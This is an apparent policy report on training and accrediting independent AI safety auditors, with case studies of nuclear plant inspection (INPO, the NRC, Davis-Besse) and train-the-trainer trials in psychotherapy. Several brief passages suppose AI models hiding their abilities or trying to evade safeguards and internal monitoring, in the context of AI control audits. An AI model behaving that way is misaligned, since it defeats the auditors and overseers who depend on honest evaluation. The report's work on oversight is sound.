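Cost could affect how thorough the audits are. AVERI is a non-profit that designs standards for audits and is led by Miles Brundage, formerly head of policy research at OpenAI. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) reports that it was trying to raise $13 million to pay for 14 staff and two years of operations. That is about $464,000 per person per year, including overheads, so an audit of four person-years would cost nearly $1.9 million at the same rate. AVERI is a think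 tank, so its costs are only a rough guide to an auditor's. Illinois can fine a developer at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the state's Attorney General can bring a case. Most companies would probably hire an auditor anyway to avoid alarming their customers, but fines of this size do little to discourage a cheap and shallow audit.

### Why so few people qualify

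Finding even a few dozen auditors is difficult because each team needs an unusual mix of skills. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas who teaches some of these skills, told Irwin that very few people can answer the technical questions or the related questions about how AI companies govern themselves. An auditor needs to answer both. If a company has promised to test every model before its own staff use it, the auditor has to find out who could approve an exception and whether anyone did, and also judge whether the tests would have revealed a dangerous model. A lawyer might manage the first task and a machine learning researcher the second.

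Nat Purser, who directs US policy at AVERI, called continuous auditing "a really intensive ask" but not an insurmountable one. Other countries may soon compete for the same auditors. Nearly 30 have supported a joint statement calling for independent evaluations of AI, according to Finland's foreign ministry.

Even METR was once reluctant to call itself an auditor. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* explains that METR had not meant to claim it had audited anything. Its priority was to develop the science of evaluation, and whether it did more would depend partly on whether it could hire people without neglecting that work. METR later moved into auditing when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report, while the methods were still immature.

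Independence rules shrink the pool further. Many experts hold shares in AI companies. Brundage and colleagues would not let a lead auditor own shares in the company under audit, but former employees of a private company may be unable to sell theirs at short notice. Other professions also often doubt an auditor's independence once a single client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. A specialist firm that audited only the five leading AI companies, for equal fees, would get 20% of its income from each, exceeding either limit. It would need at least seven clients paying equal fees to get below 15%. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AI may need a higher limit, or that audit firms may have to take on other kinds of work.

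Such limits favour large accounting and consulting firms because they have many other clients. Brundage told Fortune that existing accounting, assurance and testing firms could take on AI safety audits, or new companies could form to do them. The large firms know how to gather evidence and document an opinion, but probably employ few people who can tell whether a model is hiding its abilities. METR and Apollo Research have such people but depend on a few AI companies for access. The obvious solution is a joint team, which is central to the most detailed proposal for accrediting auditors.

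### A profession without a job description

Accreditation is formal recognition that a person, organisation or training course meets a set standard of competence. In December 2023 a group of researchers and company founders, including Rumman Chowdhury, launched the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors, which planned a code of conduct, a training curriculum and eventually a certification programme, as Semafor's *New group aims to professionalize AI auditing* (2023) reported. Three years later, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that neither the criteria nor the institutions for certifying AI evaluators exist yet.

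One reason for the slow progress may be that people who write about AI audits do not agree on what an auditor is. The review *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* selected 58 documents from 4,259, and only 26 of them used the word "auditor". Some used it for an employee of the audited organisation, some for an outsider, and one for an outsider who works with the organisation to obtain information. Most often, they did not specify the auditor's position, qualifications or skills.

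Nearly two-thirds of the documents divided the auditing among several roles, with an average of three per document. In about 40%, the system's users took a leading part. Shared work can be valuable. In one audit of AI for radiology, a radiologist and a data scientist were to spend hours together reading every case in which the AI had failed. But the documents rarely made clear who was responsible for the conclusion, and fewer than 5% cited an established standard. In American aviation, by contrast, third-party auditors must complete specified training.

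The review covers only audits of how the parts of an AI system work together, and its document search dates from November 2024. It therefore provides little information about how METR or Accenture divides the work today. It does show that anyone who sets an exam for AI auditors cannot simply copy a job description from the literature.

### The accreditation proposal

Brundage and colleagues propose a programme that would start with a general qualification in AI systems, audit methods and ethics. Auditors could add endorsements in specialties, including capability evaluation, information security, biosecurity and AI control (ways to keep a system safe even if it tries to evade its safeguards). Organisations could also earn accreditation, based on their qualified staff and how well they manage quality. The programme would raise its requirements as the profession matured.

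People without accreditation could take limited roles, such as technical analysis. The proposal emphasises universities, where students, postdoctoral researchers and professors have many of the necessary technical skills and might welcome the extra income. A doctoral student could spend a summer analysing test transcripts for one part of an audit and take the general exam that autumn. After several more audits, the student might earn a specialist endorsement.

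The student would do this work in a team drawn from several organisations, such as an accounting firm, a testing laboratory and a biosecurity group. The student would see how accountants record evidence and how testers question a model. A lead auditor would be responsible for the whole audit, including its scope, conclusions and report, which would fix the unclear responsibility that the review found. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that lead auditors might sign their findings, which has improved results in financial auditing. They acknowledge that mixed teams have drawbacks, such as uneven quality and conflicts of interest that are harder to track.

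An independent body would then oversee the auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the United States created after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The AI version would be a non-profit whose standards the government approves, and it could inspect audits, fine auditors and withdraw accreditation. For example, it could give a second auditor the same access and have them repeat an audit. If the two disagree, either somebody made a mistake or the method is unreliable, and the oversight body needs to know which. Repeating one audit in ten would add only about two person-years of work a year to the 20 in the Illinois example, but with five audits a year, there would be one repeat every two years.

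Such a body would take time to set up. In the meantime, Brundage and colleagues want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for public reports, at least every quarter, on how many auditors there are and how good their work is. They also worry that auditors may decline to examine the most dangerous AI systems for fear of lawsuits, because auditors earn little compared with the damage an advanced system could cause. They therefore propose narrow legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow accepted practice.

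Kalkar and colleagues propose a similar credential but divide the powers differently. One body would certify individual evaluators, and another would decide which organisations qualify as IVOs. The second body would not evaluate AI systems itself, to avoid a conflict of interest. Evaluators would have to renew their certificates periodically, as holders of one well-known privacy qualification do every two years. An IVO's status would cover only certain work, so a specialist in AI tutors for schools would not automatically be allowed to assess a model's hacking ability.

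The larger disagreement is about which organisations auditors should assess. Brundage and colleagues concentrate on companies at the frontier. Kalkar and colleagues also want IVOs to evaluate AI where hospitals, employers and other organisations use it, when the risks are high enough. That would require people who understand each setting, including people the system affects, and could require far more auditors than the dozens estimated above, which cover only five companies. Several contributors to each paper work for organisations that assess AI or promote such assessment. Both groups therefore have some interest in the outcome, which makes their agreement on the need for accreditation weaker evidence than it might appear.

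The two kinds of auditor need partly different skills, despite their shared name. Someone who checks a hiring tool for unfair rejections may need to know employment law and statistics, but not how to attack a laboratory's internal monitoring. A general qualification with separate specialties could serve both groups. The scarce frontier specialists would then have to teach only trainees planning to do frontier work.

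### Researchers as a source of auditors

Potential recruits seem plentiful. If only 2% of the roughly 2,000 research fellows expected in AI safety programmes in 2026 became auditors, that would be 40 people, twice the rough estimate for Illinois.

But these programmes mainly teach research. A research fellow typically chooses an open question, tries several approaches and writes up the most interesting result. An auditor tests someone else's claim against criteria set beforehand, and has to document a dull result as carefully as a surprising one. Fellows learn to run experiments and read transcripts, which is useful for an evaluator. They are less likely to learn how to interview a nervous manager or keep a finding in a report when the client wants it removed.

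A good fellow could probably do useful technical work on an audit within a few months, but leading one would take much longer. For the compliance audits in Illinois, former financial auditors or lawyers might be ready sooner than researchers, because much of the work is comparing written commitments with records. They would still need a technical colleague to recognise when a test proves less than the company claims. The number of fellowship graduates is therefore a poor measure of the supply of auditors. A better measure would be the number of people who have completed a supervised audit, with a separate count of those who have led one.

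The law affects whether training is limited by the number of mentors or by the number of places on audit teams. Suppose every team has room for two trainees. The five audits in Illinois would provide ten places a year, and the 20 assessments in Massachusetts would provide 40. In the growth formula, 20 experts who teach half the time can train 40 people, so under a law like the one in Illinois, places on real audits would run out well before mentors did.

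Under a law like the Massachusetts proposal, there would be enough training places, but the mentors would also have to do most of the audits. The same 20 experts would have only ten person-years left for work that needs about 50, so their time would be the limit for at least the first two years. Strict laws create training places, but they need to take effect more slowly so that experts have time to teach in those places.

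Other work could add training places in the meantime. Connecticut's pilot could take trainees if its IVOs agreed. Voluntary audits of smaller AI companies could also take them. Auditors could turn finished cases into exercises, with the confidential details changed. These exercises can test whether a trainee notices bad news, although they cannot teach how a company reacts to it.

### Accrediting poor methods

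An exam written in 2027 would test people mainly on the methods of 2026, some of which are poor, as the incidents at Irregular showed. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024) had already described a gap between principles and practice in AI auditing, and found that it was even wider for the newer methods of auditing for safety.

Brundage and colleagues share this concern about their own proposal. Standards usually take years to update, while AI capabilities can change within months. Companies also tend to optimise for whatever an auditor measures. At the highest of the proposal's four levels of assurance, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet has a method for doing this, so no exam can test people on it. A common syllabus might also give all auditors the same blind spots, and training more auditors would not remove them.

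The best reply is to examine results instead of methods. An examiner could plant flaws, like those suggested earlier for measuring shared blind spots, let candidates look for them in any way they like, and count what they find. A candidate with a better method would score higher, even if the examiner had never seen the method. The examiner would need to replace the flaws often, or training courses would begin to teach them.

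Kalkar and colleagues also distinguish whether a person applies a method correctly from whether the method works. Forensic methods have had to be reviewed separately from the skill of examiners. At first, their designation body would check only what it can verify now, such as expertise and quality management, and it would require validated methods as they became available. An IVO would also have to disclose when no reliable method exists for a question. Under Ohio's bill, the state could withdraw an IVO's licence if its methods became obsolete. Some industries, such as nuclear power, also accredit the training course, so an accreditor can demand a better course without re-examining everyone.

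These replies are more convincing for individuals than for organisations. California will ask would-be IVOs for documented methods, and an IVO may be reluctant to improve a method if the state has to approve the change. The agency could reduce this risk by letting IVOs update their methods freely and explain the changes afterwards.

The Illinois audits begin in 2028 whether or not anyone has accredited the auditors. If accreditation waits for better methods, each developer will largely decide for itself who is competent. A credential that expires after two years seems better than that, even if part of the first syllabus turns out to be wrong.

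### Protecting the first auditors from competition

The people who get accredited first could also keep others out. They would probably write the syllabus and mark the exams, and they would earn more if auditors remained scarce. Developers in Illinois could not choose to go without an audit. Even a reasonable requirement might limit entry. If a lead auditor must already have led two audits under supervision, and there are five audits a year, the profession could produce at most two or three new lead auditors annually, and only if the established ones gave up every leading role.

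Limited roles for people without accreditation help newcomers start, but don't help them advance. Brundage and colleagues also want many members of the oversight body's board to come from outside both the AI and audit industries. They argue for a large and varied pool of auditors, and want policymakers to support training or new entrants if the work becomes too concentrated. Kalkar and colleagues would adjust the requirements to an IVO's size, so a small IVO could show detailed protocols and declarations of interests instead of employing a compliance department. Simulated audits could count towards the experience that lead auditors need, which would ease the bottleneck in the example.

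But more competition could make audits worse if companies choose their own auditors. Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, argues that a market for audits will always favour speed and low cost over safety. He cites the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans, and if an analyst would not give a package the top rating, the bank went to a more compliant agency. Government certification of the agencies did not prevent this. Penalties may not prevent it either. Scholl notes that the accountants of FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, were fined only $745,000.

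He mainly criticizes a voluntary scheme that gives developers some protection from lawsuits if they pass an audit, which gives them an unusually strong reason to look for a lenient auditor. But Illinois developers will also hire their own auditors, who will have much the same incentive to please their clients. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who worked on the state's auditor laws, told Jefferson Public Radio that such contracts can create a conflict of interest.

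Under Kalkar and colleagues' proposal, companies would no longer choose their auditors. Developers would pay compulsory fees into a fund, and an independent administrator would assign and pay the IVOs. New auditors would then compete to satisfy the administrator instead of the company. This seems a better protection against leniency than keeping the number of auditors small. It would also help with evaluators' lack of a viable business model, a problem that Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, raised in CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). But a fund needs legislation, and with only two or three qualified IVOs, the administrator would have little choice either.

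### Government audits until private auditors are ready

Jacobs and Beyer's plan allows for private auditors not being ready in time. Jacobs told Irwin that their bill would include a transition to "a real IVO ecosystem", with government doing some of the work in the meantime. They had not released the bill's text by mid-November, so it is unclear which agency would do that work or for how long.

Irwin reports that most people working on IVOs in the United States think that government is too slow for this technology and that politics would interfere with staffing and funding. For the first few years, though, the Institute for Security and Technology's argument for a government team looks stronger, because a single government team does not need to win clients and can start before anyone has built an accreditation system.

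However, it would need more money. At AVERI's cost per person, the whole reported budget of CAISI, the American testing center, would pay for about 21 people, enough to cover the Illinois workload if the center stopped all its other work. The 50 person-years in the Massachusetts example would cost about $23 million a year, which is still much less than Anthropic plans to invest in evaluation capacity.

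The choice of agency could create a conflict of interest. CAISI's parent, the Commerce Department, would license IVOs under the FRONTIER Act. If the new bill also gave CAISI the interim audits, the department would be licensing the organisations meant to replace its own team. It might find reasons to delay them, or approve them too early because it was short of staff. Kalkar and colleagues' rule that the licensing body should not conduct evaluations would prohibit this arrangement.

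The transition also needs to include training. If government auditors work alone for three years and then withdraw, the private IVOs will have licences but little experience. It would be better to include two or three people from an IVO in each government audit. The next year the IVO could lead the audit, and a government auditor could repeat part of it as a check. The law could then transfer each company's audits to IVOs once an IVO had led an audit there and the government's check had reached the same conclusions.

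## Inspectors, peer reviewers and accredited training in nuclear power

American nuclear plants have had both government inspectors and private evaluators for more than 40 years. The arrangement dates from the March 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, when a valve stuck open and cooling water escaped from the reactor. The operators thought the system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply, and part of the core melted.

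The Kemeny Commission, the presidential inquiry, concluded that the operators' training was seriously deficient. It may have been good enough for normal operation, but too little of it dealt with major accidents. Such a gap is easy to miss because an operator can work for years without facing an emergency that would expose it.

Later that year the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit that evaluates plants, oversees their training and circulates lessons from faults. The commission helped influence that decision, according to INPO's chapter in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*. The NRC, the federal regulator, kept its legal authority over every plant.

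### Four jobs

| Job | Employer | Main task | Who checks the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed reactor operator | The plant's owner | Runs the reactor | NRC examiners and inspectors |
| Plant instructor | The plant's owner | Trains operators, technicians and engineers | INPO teams and an accrediting board |
| Resident inspector | The NRC | Checks that the plant follows federal rules | NRC managers |
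| INPO evaluator | INPO, or another power company | Compares the plant with the industry's best practice | INPO managers |

The NRC inspects for compliance with federal rules, while INPO measures plants against standards of excellence that often go beyond those rules. If INPO finds something the plant may have to report to the NRC, it tells the plant's managers and lets them report it. If they don't, INPO has to make sure the NRC finds out.

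INPO's first experts had already worked with reactors. Its first president, Admiral E. P. Wilkinson, had commanded the first nuclear submarine, and an early meeting transcript in the NRC archive shows that power company executives served on his board. Devanney, a blogger on nuclear power, credits INPO's success to inspection teams of experienced plant operators who knew where to look for problems. He is not a neutral judge, since he calls the NRC's inspectors inept. Still, an industry that already had reactor operators could clearly staff an evaluation body faster than one that had to train them first.

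### How INPO evaluates a plant

INPO teams visit each plant about every two years. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) describes a full evaluation, and much of the method is still in use.

Before the visit, the team studies the plant's performance data. Under the current rules, evaluators also observe the plant in advance during a shutdown or another busy period, when people are probably more likely to take shortcuts.

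In 2007 a team had 15 to 20 members, including INPO staff, senior reactor operators and other peers from different companies, peers from the host company, and an executive adviser. They covered operations, maintenance, engineering, radiation protection, chemistry, training, and how well the departments worked together.

On site, the evaluators watch people work and compare what they see with written objectives. They also watch operating crews handle emergencies in a simulator, which tests the skill the Kemeny Commission found lacking. They check whether the plant has corrected earlier problems and acted on the recommendations INPO made after events at other plants. During one of these checks, evaluators found a transformer fault that would probably have led to a catastrophic failure.

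At the end, the team presents its findings to the power company's chief executive and scores the plant from 1 (excellent) to 5. The team can also share impressions it cannot yet prove, so the chief executive may learn of a decline before it appears in the data. The company then commits in writing to specific corrections, and the next team checks whether they worked.

INPO has since made the process more flexible. Full reviews, with teams of 18 to 25 people, now follow the rules of the World Association of Nuclear Operators, an international body founded after the Chernobyl accident. Halfway between these reviews, INPO sends a team of four or more people, depending on the plant's performance. Between visits, INPO staff monitor performance data, with one leader for about every six plants. This puts more effort into weak plants, but a plant whose records look better than the condition of its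 equipment will get one of the smallest teams.

### Peers who return to their own plants

INPO has about 305 permanent employees and a total staff of about 375, so roughly 70 are on loan. Loans from power companies last 18 to 24 months. At that rate, between 35 and 47 people a year return to their employers after evaluating and helping other plants.

INPO borrows many more people for short assignments, and expected to borrow about 650 peers in 2025. If each assignment takes two weeks, an illustrative figure, they supply about 25 person-years of work. That adds little to a staff of 375, but it gives hundreds of people a close look at how another plant solves problems they also have. A maintenance supervisor who finds poorly stored spare parts at another plant will probably check the storeroom at their own plant.

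Very little of this would count as teaching in the growth formula, because nobody has to run a class. But the number of peers measures only how many people had the chance to learn, and some may have changed nothing when they got home.

Borrowed peers also have a conflict of interest, because a company whose plant they criticize harshly may later send staff to review theirs. INPO's permanent employees reduce this risk because they have no plant to protect. They also see many more plants than a peer does, so they can more easily notice when a team has been too generous.

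### Accreditation of training

In 1985 the industry set up the National Academy for Nuclear Training under INPO. It accredits each plant's training programmes for about a dozen kinds of job, from reactor operators to chemistry technicians.

A plant first evaluates its own programme, and then a team from INPO and other power companies visits. The separate National Nuclear Accrediting Board then decides on accreditation. In 2007 each sitting of the board had five members, and no more than two could come from power companies. The others came from colleges, training in other industries, and a list of people nominated by the NRC. The board can renew accreditation, put a programme on probation or withdraw its accreditation. Renewal is now due every six years, up from every four in 2007.

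In 2006 the board considered 160 programmes at 27 plants and renewed accreditation for 148. It put the other 12, all at two plants, on probation for six months. Both plants invested in considerable improvements and regained full accreditation. The 92.5% renewal rate could mean that most programmes were good or that the board was lenient, but the probations show that renewal was not automatic.

The standards require plants to base training on actual weaknesses. Suppose crews in the simulator are slow to recognise a small leak. The plant's managers and instructors first work out whether the cause is missing knowledge, a confusing procedure or a badly placed instrument. If the crews lack knowledge, they design, prepare and teach a lesson, then check whether the crews recognise leaks faster. If the instrument is badly placed, they should move it, because teaching will not fix the problem.

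Since 1993 an NRC rule has set requirements for training plant staff, and the NRC accepts INPO-managed accreditation as a way to meet them. The NRC therefore does not have to build its own accreditation system, but it could miss any problem that INPO's system misses. It reduces that risk by observing accrediting board sessions, and it can ask to join the teams that visit plants.

The academy also recruits newcomers. For 2007–2008 it budgeted $850,000 for 120 scholarships and 22 graduate fellowships, or about $6,000 per student. Over the previous five years, 56% of scholarship students and 75% of fellowship students had taken jobs in American nuclear power. These would be high retention rates in the growth formula, but students who chose nuclear engineering were already likely to seek such jobs.

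### Why a private score has force

INPO cannot fine or close a plant, but its score matters, partly because it affects insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the power companies own collectively, checks INPO's evaluation reports for anything that could affect whether it can insure a plant. The results also affect what members pay. INPO can suspend a company that refuses to cooperate, which would limit the company's ability to get insurance. As of 2007, it had never needed to. Devanney thinks a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

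Other chief executives supply the rest of the pressure. In 1983, INPO began giving them an assessment of each plant at their annual workshop, and this developed into the five-point score. If a company doesn't respond to a poor result, INPO's chief executive speaks to the company's chief executive and can then go to its board of directors. The company may also have to appear before INPO's board, which consists mostly of chief executives from other power companies. INPO also helps run a course for new directors of these companies, so some directors will know what a bad score means.

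Nuclear utility executives have a strong reason to care about one another's plants. A serious accident anywhere could turn the public and the government against all of them, and American law makes reactor owners share the cost of compensation. The title of Joseph Rees's 1994 book about the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), *Hostages of Each Other*, describes their position. This shared risk gives them a reason to press a weak company to improve, but also to keep its weakness quiet.

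### How resident inspectors qualify and rotate

Resident inspectors work at the plant every day. The NRC's *Resident Inspector Program* began as a trial in 1974, five years before the Three Mile Island accident. Residents inspect the plant, respond to incidents and publish the basis for their findings in quarterly reports. A senior resident can start enforcement action with approval from regional managers, a power that INPO's evaluators do not have.

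New inspectors start with NRC courses on the agency, the technology and the inspector's role. According to the NRC inspection manual, a trainee who completes the early phases and passes a site readiness assessment can join a plant as an apprentice. The NRC's *Resident Inspector Technical Proficiency Training and Qualification Journal and Instructions for Completion* (2025) also calls for on-the-job instructors, mentors and a board that conducts a practical assessment. A senior post requires full qualification. The system takes a lot of experienced people's time, but trainees have to show competence at a real plant as well as in a classroom.

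Good training can go to waste if the NRC assigns people to the wrong plants. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC’s First-line Nuclear Defenders* describes two students of a former NRC instructor who taught a course on boiling water reactors. One had 30 years' experience with pressurised water reactors, a different design, and most of it was little use in his new work. The other did very well on the course and was promptly assigned to a pressurised water reactor. The article also cites a survey in which 19% of respondents felt the NRC did not properly consider inspectors' expertise when assigning them to plants.

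Resident inspectors usually live near the plant and could easily befriend the people they inspect, a form of capture that also worries bank supervisors. They must disclose earlier relationships with plant staff or contractors, and the NRC discourages them from joining social activities with plant employees. No resident may stay at one plant for more than seven years, according to the NRC (2022). Residents also do some inspections at other plants, which the NRC says is "to enhance objectivity".

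The NRC loses some local knowledge when it rotates inspectors, since a new inspector doesn't know which pump has always been noisy. But the loss is manageable if the inspectors at a plant rotate at different times. If two residents start three and a half years apart and both stay for the full seven years, one of them will always have at least three and a half years' experience there. The agency also keeps the departing inspector's general skill. Staggered rotation works only if the NRC can fill the posts, and since 2024 it has used a formal set of indicators to track whether it can recruit and keep residents (NRC's *Resident Inspector Retention and Recruitment Program Monitoring and Assessment* (2024)).

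### The performance record

Plants have improved enormously since the early 1980s, according to INPO's two accounts.

| Measure | Early 1980s | 2007 | End of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output as a share of the maximum | 63% | Above 91% | Above 93% |
| Automatic emergency shutdowns per plant per year | 6 | 0 at most plants | – |
| Radiation dose to workers, and industrial accidents | High | About one-seventh of the 1980s level | Near record lows |

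The output figures are not quite comparable, because the first two measure the electricity a plant produced and the last measures what it could have produced. This hardly affects the main comparison, in which a typical plant rose from 63% to 91% and so generated about 44% more electricity from the same capacity. Progress has since become harder. INPO wants to halve the number of serious events by 2030 compared with 2021 and admits that this is proving difficult. Emergency shutdowns also rose in late 2023 and early 2024, after two years of record lows.

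It is impossible to tell from these numbers how much of the improvement came from training. Every company licensed to run or build an American commercial plant has belonged to INPO continuously, so there are no plants outside INPO to compare with. The baseline also comes from the early 1980s, when INPO already existed. Training, evaluations, shared fault reports and pressure from insurers all changed at roughly the same time.

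Better equipment also helped. INPO acknowledges that replacing steam generators, the large heat exchangers in some plants, contributed to the decline in leaks. Owners also had a strong financial reason to keep their reactors running and refuel them faster. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth*, INPO's Place gives most of the credit to the power companies' own teams.

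The best evidence about operators' skills comes from a narrower campaign that INPO began after noticing, in 2016, a rise in events caused by weak basic operating skills. Over the next two years, its staff made more than 20 visits to the plants responsible and watched operators in training and at work. INPO says performance then improved and has stayed better. The visits probably helped, but INPO chose plants that had just had a bad period, and some would have recovered anyway.

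A researcher could learn more from the 1980s, when plants presumably received their first accreditations at different times. If accidents and emergency shutdowns fell faster at accredited plants than at those still waiting, that would be decent evidence that the training helped. It would not be conclusive, because the best-managed plants may have qualified first.

### Davis-Besse

In early 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Boric acid from the cooling water had leaked through a cracked nozzle and eaten through about six inches of steel, leaving only a thin stainless steel lining to hold back the high-pressure water. The corrosion had probably been under way for years.

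The NRC's task force concluded that the plant had not given safety problems enough attention. It also criticised the NRC and the industry for not following up properly on similar problems elsewhere, and the NRC for failing to put together information it already had. Congress's audit office, the GAO, reached a similar conclusion in a May 2004 report, reprinted in the record of a U.S. Senate hearing. The GAO found that NRC inspectors had known about signs of leakage and corrosion but had not recognised their importance. The NRC had also considered the plant's owner a good performer, so it had inspected the plant less.

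The inspectors had access to the evidence, but they needed to know what boric acid does to steel and to connect the signs at one plant with reports from others. Rules against friendships with plant staff would not have prevented this failure. A qualified inspector can still lack the specialist knowledge needed to recognise a particular fault.

INPO did not prevent it either. Its teams visited plants about every two years, so at least one had probably been to Davis-Besse while the lid was corroding. INPO's account of the event focuses on the plant's safety culture (the values and behaviour that make safety the priority) and does not discuss what its own evaluators missed. INPO and the NRC may have missed the corrosion for the same reason, since both were likely to trust the same records and the plant's good reputation.

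INPO's response was fairly thorough. It told every plant to discuss the case with all its nuclear managers and supervisors, assess its own safety culture regularly, and resolve any abnormal sign that nobody could readily explain. Evaluators then reviewed what each plant had done. In 2003 INPO also began separate visits on boric acid corrosion and cracking, with experts who had skills its ordinary teams usually lacked. These visits address the technical failure most directly, since even a general evaluator who cares deeply about safety may not know what boric acid deposits mean.

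The reputation problem could return, because INPO now sends its smallest teams to the plants that seem strongest. The NRC has also discussed moving its team inspection of how plants find and fix their own problems, until now held every two years, to a list of special and infrequent inspections. Both changes save effort at good plants. To make them safer, the NRC and INPO could send a full team of specialists to a few randomly chosen, highly rated plants each year.

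### Confidential findings

INPO keeps its reports on individual plants confidential. Members may not distribute them outside their own organisations and are expected to keep them out of lawsuits. INPO argues that plant staff will speak frankly only if it keeps their comments private and uses them constructively. This is plausible, because a shift supervisor who thinks a comment may appear in a newspaper or courtroom will probably say less, and some of the most useful warnings are impressions that nobody can prove yet.

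The insurer receives INPO's reports, and in 2007 INPO encouraged plants to let the NRC read them on site. The NRC publishes its own inspection findings, so people who live near a plant have some information. But those findings are a poor substitute when the NRC has missed the problem too, as it had at Davis-Besse.

Secrecy also makes INPO hard to evaluate. INPO reported in 2007 that no plant had received the worst score for more than a decade, and its recent chapter in the NRC report says the number of plants with low scores has fallen substantially. Either the plants have improved or INPO has become more reluctant to give bad scores. Improved performance figures support the first explanation, but outsiders cannot check individual scores against what later happened at each plant.

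INPO could publish more without exposing the people who speak to its teams. Each year, it could release the number of plants at each score, along with individual plants' scores from ten years earlier, while keeping interviews and unproven impressions private. Plant managers might still object to having an old, poor score published, but researchers could then check whether poor scores had predicted trouble, and whether plants like Davis-Besse had received good scores shortly before their worst failures.

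## Trials of train-the-trainer programmes in health care

In health care, unlike in nuclear power, researchers can compare people who were trained in different ways. They have randomly assigned clinics to training by an outside expert or by a colleague the expert had prepared to teach, then listened to recordings of the staff with patients.

In a train-the-trainer programme, experts train instructors, who then train everyone else. This works only if people taught by the new instructors learn about as well as people taught by experts. Using a first cohort of AI evaluators to train others would depend on the same assumption.

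### From expert to instructor to practitioner

*Cost-effectiveness of train-the-trainer versus expert consultation training models for implementing interpersonal psychotherapy* (Raghavan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2024) describes a programme at 12 American college counselling centres. Interpersonal psychotherapy is a talking treatment for conditions such as depression and eating disorders. At each centre, the study's local director chose one therapist as the trainer. The trainer attended a two-day workshop on the treatment, then used it with up to two patients under an expert's supervision. A second workshop covered how to teach colleagues and check the quality of their work. The trainer then spent about six months teaching the centre's other therapists, with optional weekly group meetings. During this time, the trainer could also join a monthly call with the expert.

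New trainers with less experience need more practice. *Scaling-up psychological interventions in resource-poor settings* describes a cascade model in rural Pakistan, in which a UK-based specialist trained five local graduates who had never worked in mental health, and the graduates trained volunteers to help women with depression around childbirth. The graduates had 20 hours of classes followed by six months of supervised fieldwork. Supervision can also continue after the new trainers take over. In a trauma therapy programme for former combatants, which *Psychotherapeutic Intervention in the Demobilization Process* describes, four of the first counsellors taught the next group. Psychologists watched them teach, gave them feedback, and then oversaw their supervision of the trainees at least once a week.

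Global Health Partnerships (2017) found that most of the projects it studied ended before they could fully hand training over to local trainers. Trainers needed time, materials and a suitable room, as well as managers who encouraged staff to attend.

### How researchers measure fidelity

In the growth example, fidelity was the share of skill passed on in each round of training. Health researchers use the word to mean how closely a practitioner's work follows the method. They usually score both adherence, which is whether the therapist does what the treatment prescribes, and competence, which is how well the therapist does it. A therapist who asks every question in the manual at the wrong moment would score well on adherence and badly on competence.

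Raters produce the scores by listening to recorded sessions without knowing who taught the therapist. *Community program therapist adherence and competence in motivational enhancement therapy* found that the scores were related to changes in patients' motivation during sessions and to the share of drug tests that were negative.

### The trial in college counselling centres

The 12 centres with in-house trainers were half of those in a randomised trial. Wilfley, Agras and colleagues (2019) published its main results. At the other 12 centres, an expert taught all the therapists directly in the same two-day workshop on the treatment, then offered them an hour-long call each month for up to a year.

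| Measure | Taught by a colleague | Taught by an expert |
|---|---|---|
| Therapists enrolled | 95 | 89 |
| Therapists analysed | 60 | 55 |
| Average adherence, before and after | 0.03 and 0.27 | 0.05 and 0.23 |
| Average competence, before and after | 0.02 and 0.21 | 0.04 and 0.13 |
| Average cost per therapist | $3,407 | $2,055 |

Both groups improved. Competence rose 0.073 points more among therapists taught by a colleague (95% confidence interval 0.008 to 0.14), while the difference in adherence could easily be chance (p = 0.15). There is no sign that skill was lost when experts handed over the teaching.

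However, the scores were low. On a competence scale from 0 to 2, even the better group averaged about a tenth of the maximum. A single session may not call for every technique, which would make the maximum unattainable, but these were hardly expert performances. The trial suggests that new trainers can teach modest skill at least as well as experts can, but it doesn't show whether they can train people to become experts.

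One group also had a trainer in the building and could meet every week, while the other could speak to an expert once a month. The in-house trainers may have done well because they were available, and an expert who visited every week might have done better still.

More than a third of the therapists dropped out of the analysis, some because they had changed jobs or stopped seeing patients. At a later follow-up, on average 19 months after training, the colleague-taught group had kept a larger improvement in both adherence and competence, but only 23 therapists, one in eight of those who enrolled, supplied recordings. The cost study did not examine whether the students who came for treatment got better.

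Whether in-house teaching saves money depends on how many people each trainer teaches. Preparing a trainer cost $8,194 on average, and each taught about five therapists in the study. In-house teaching was only $234 cheaper per therapist than expert teaching, excluding that initial cost, so a trainer would have to teach about 35 people to recover it. Some centres also taught colleagues who were not in the study. Their running cost fell to about $894 per person, at which rate eight trainees would be enough, though nobody measured how much the extra trainees learned. Raghavan and colleagues note that about 61% of such centres lose at least one staff member a year. If a trainer leaves before teaching enough people to recover the initial cost, the centre will have spent more than it would have on expert teaching.

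### Expert teaching, local teaching and self-study

An earlier trial included a third group that had no teacher. *Teaching community program clinicians motivational interviewing using expert and train-the-trainer strategies* (Martino, Ball and colleagues, 2011) studied how 92 clinicians at 12 addiction and mental health programmes in Connecticut learned motivational interviewing, a counselling method that helps people find their own reasons to change. The researchers randomly assigned the programmes to expert teaching, teaching by a local trainer, or self-study with the training materials. Both taught groups had workshops and three monthly supervision sessions, in which supervisors rated the clinicians' work, gave feedback and coached them.

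The researchers measured adherence and competence before training, after the workshop, after supervision and 12 weeks later. They also counted how many clinicians reached the standard expected in clinical trials. Both taught groups did significantly better than the self-study group, with few differences between expert and local teaching.

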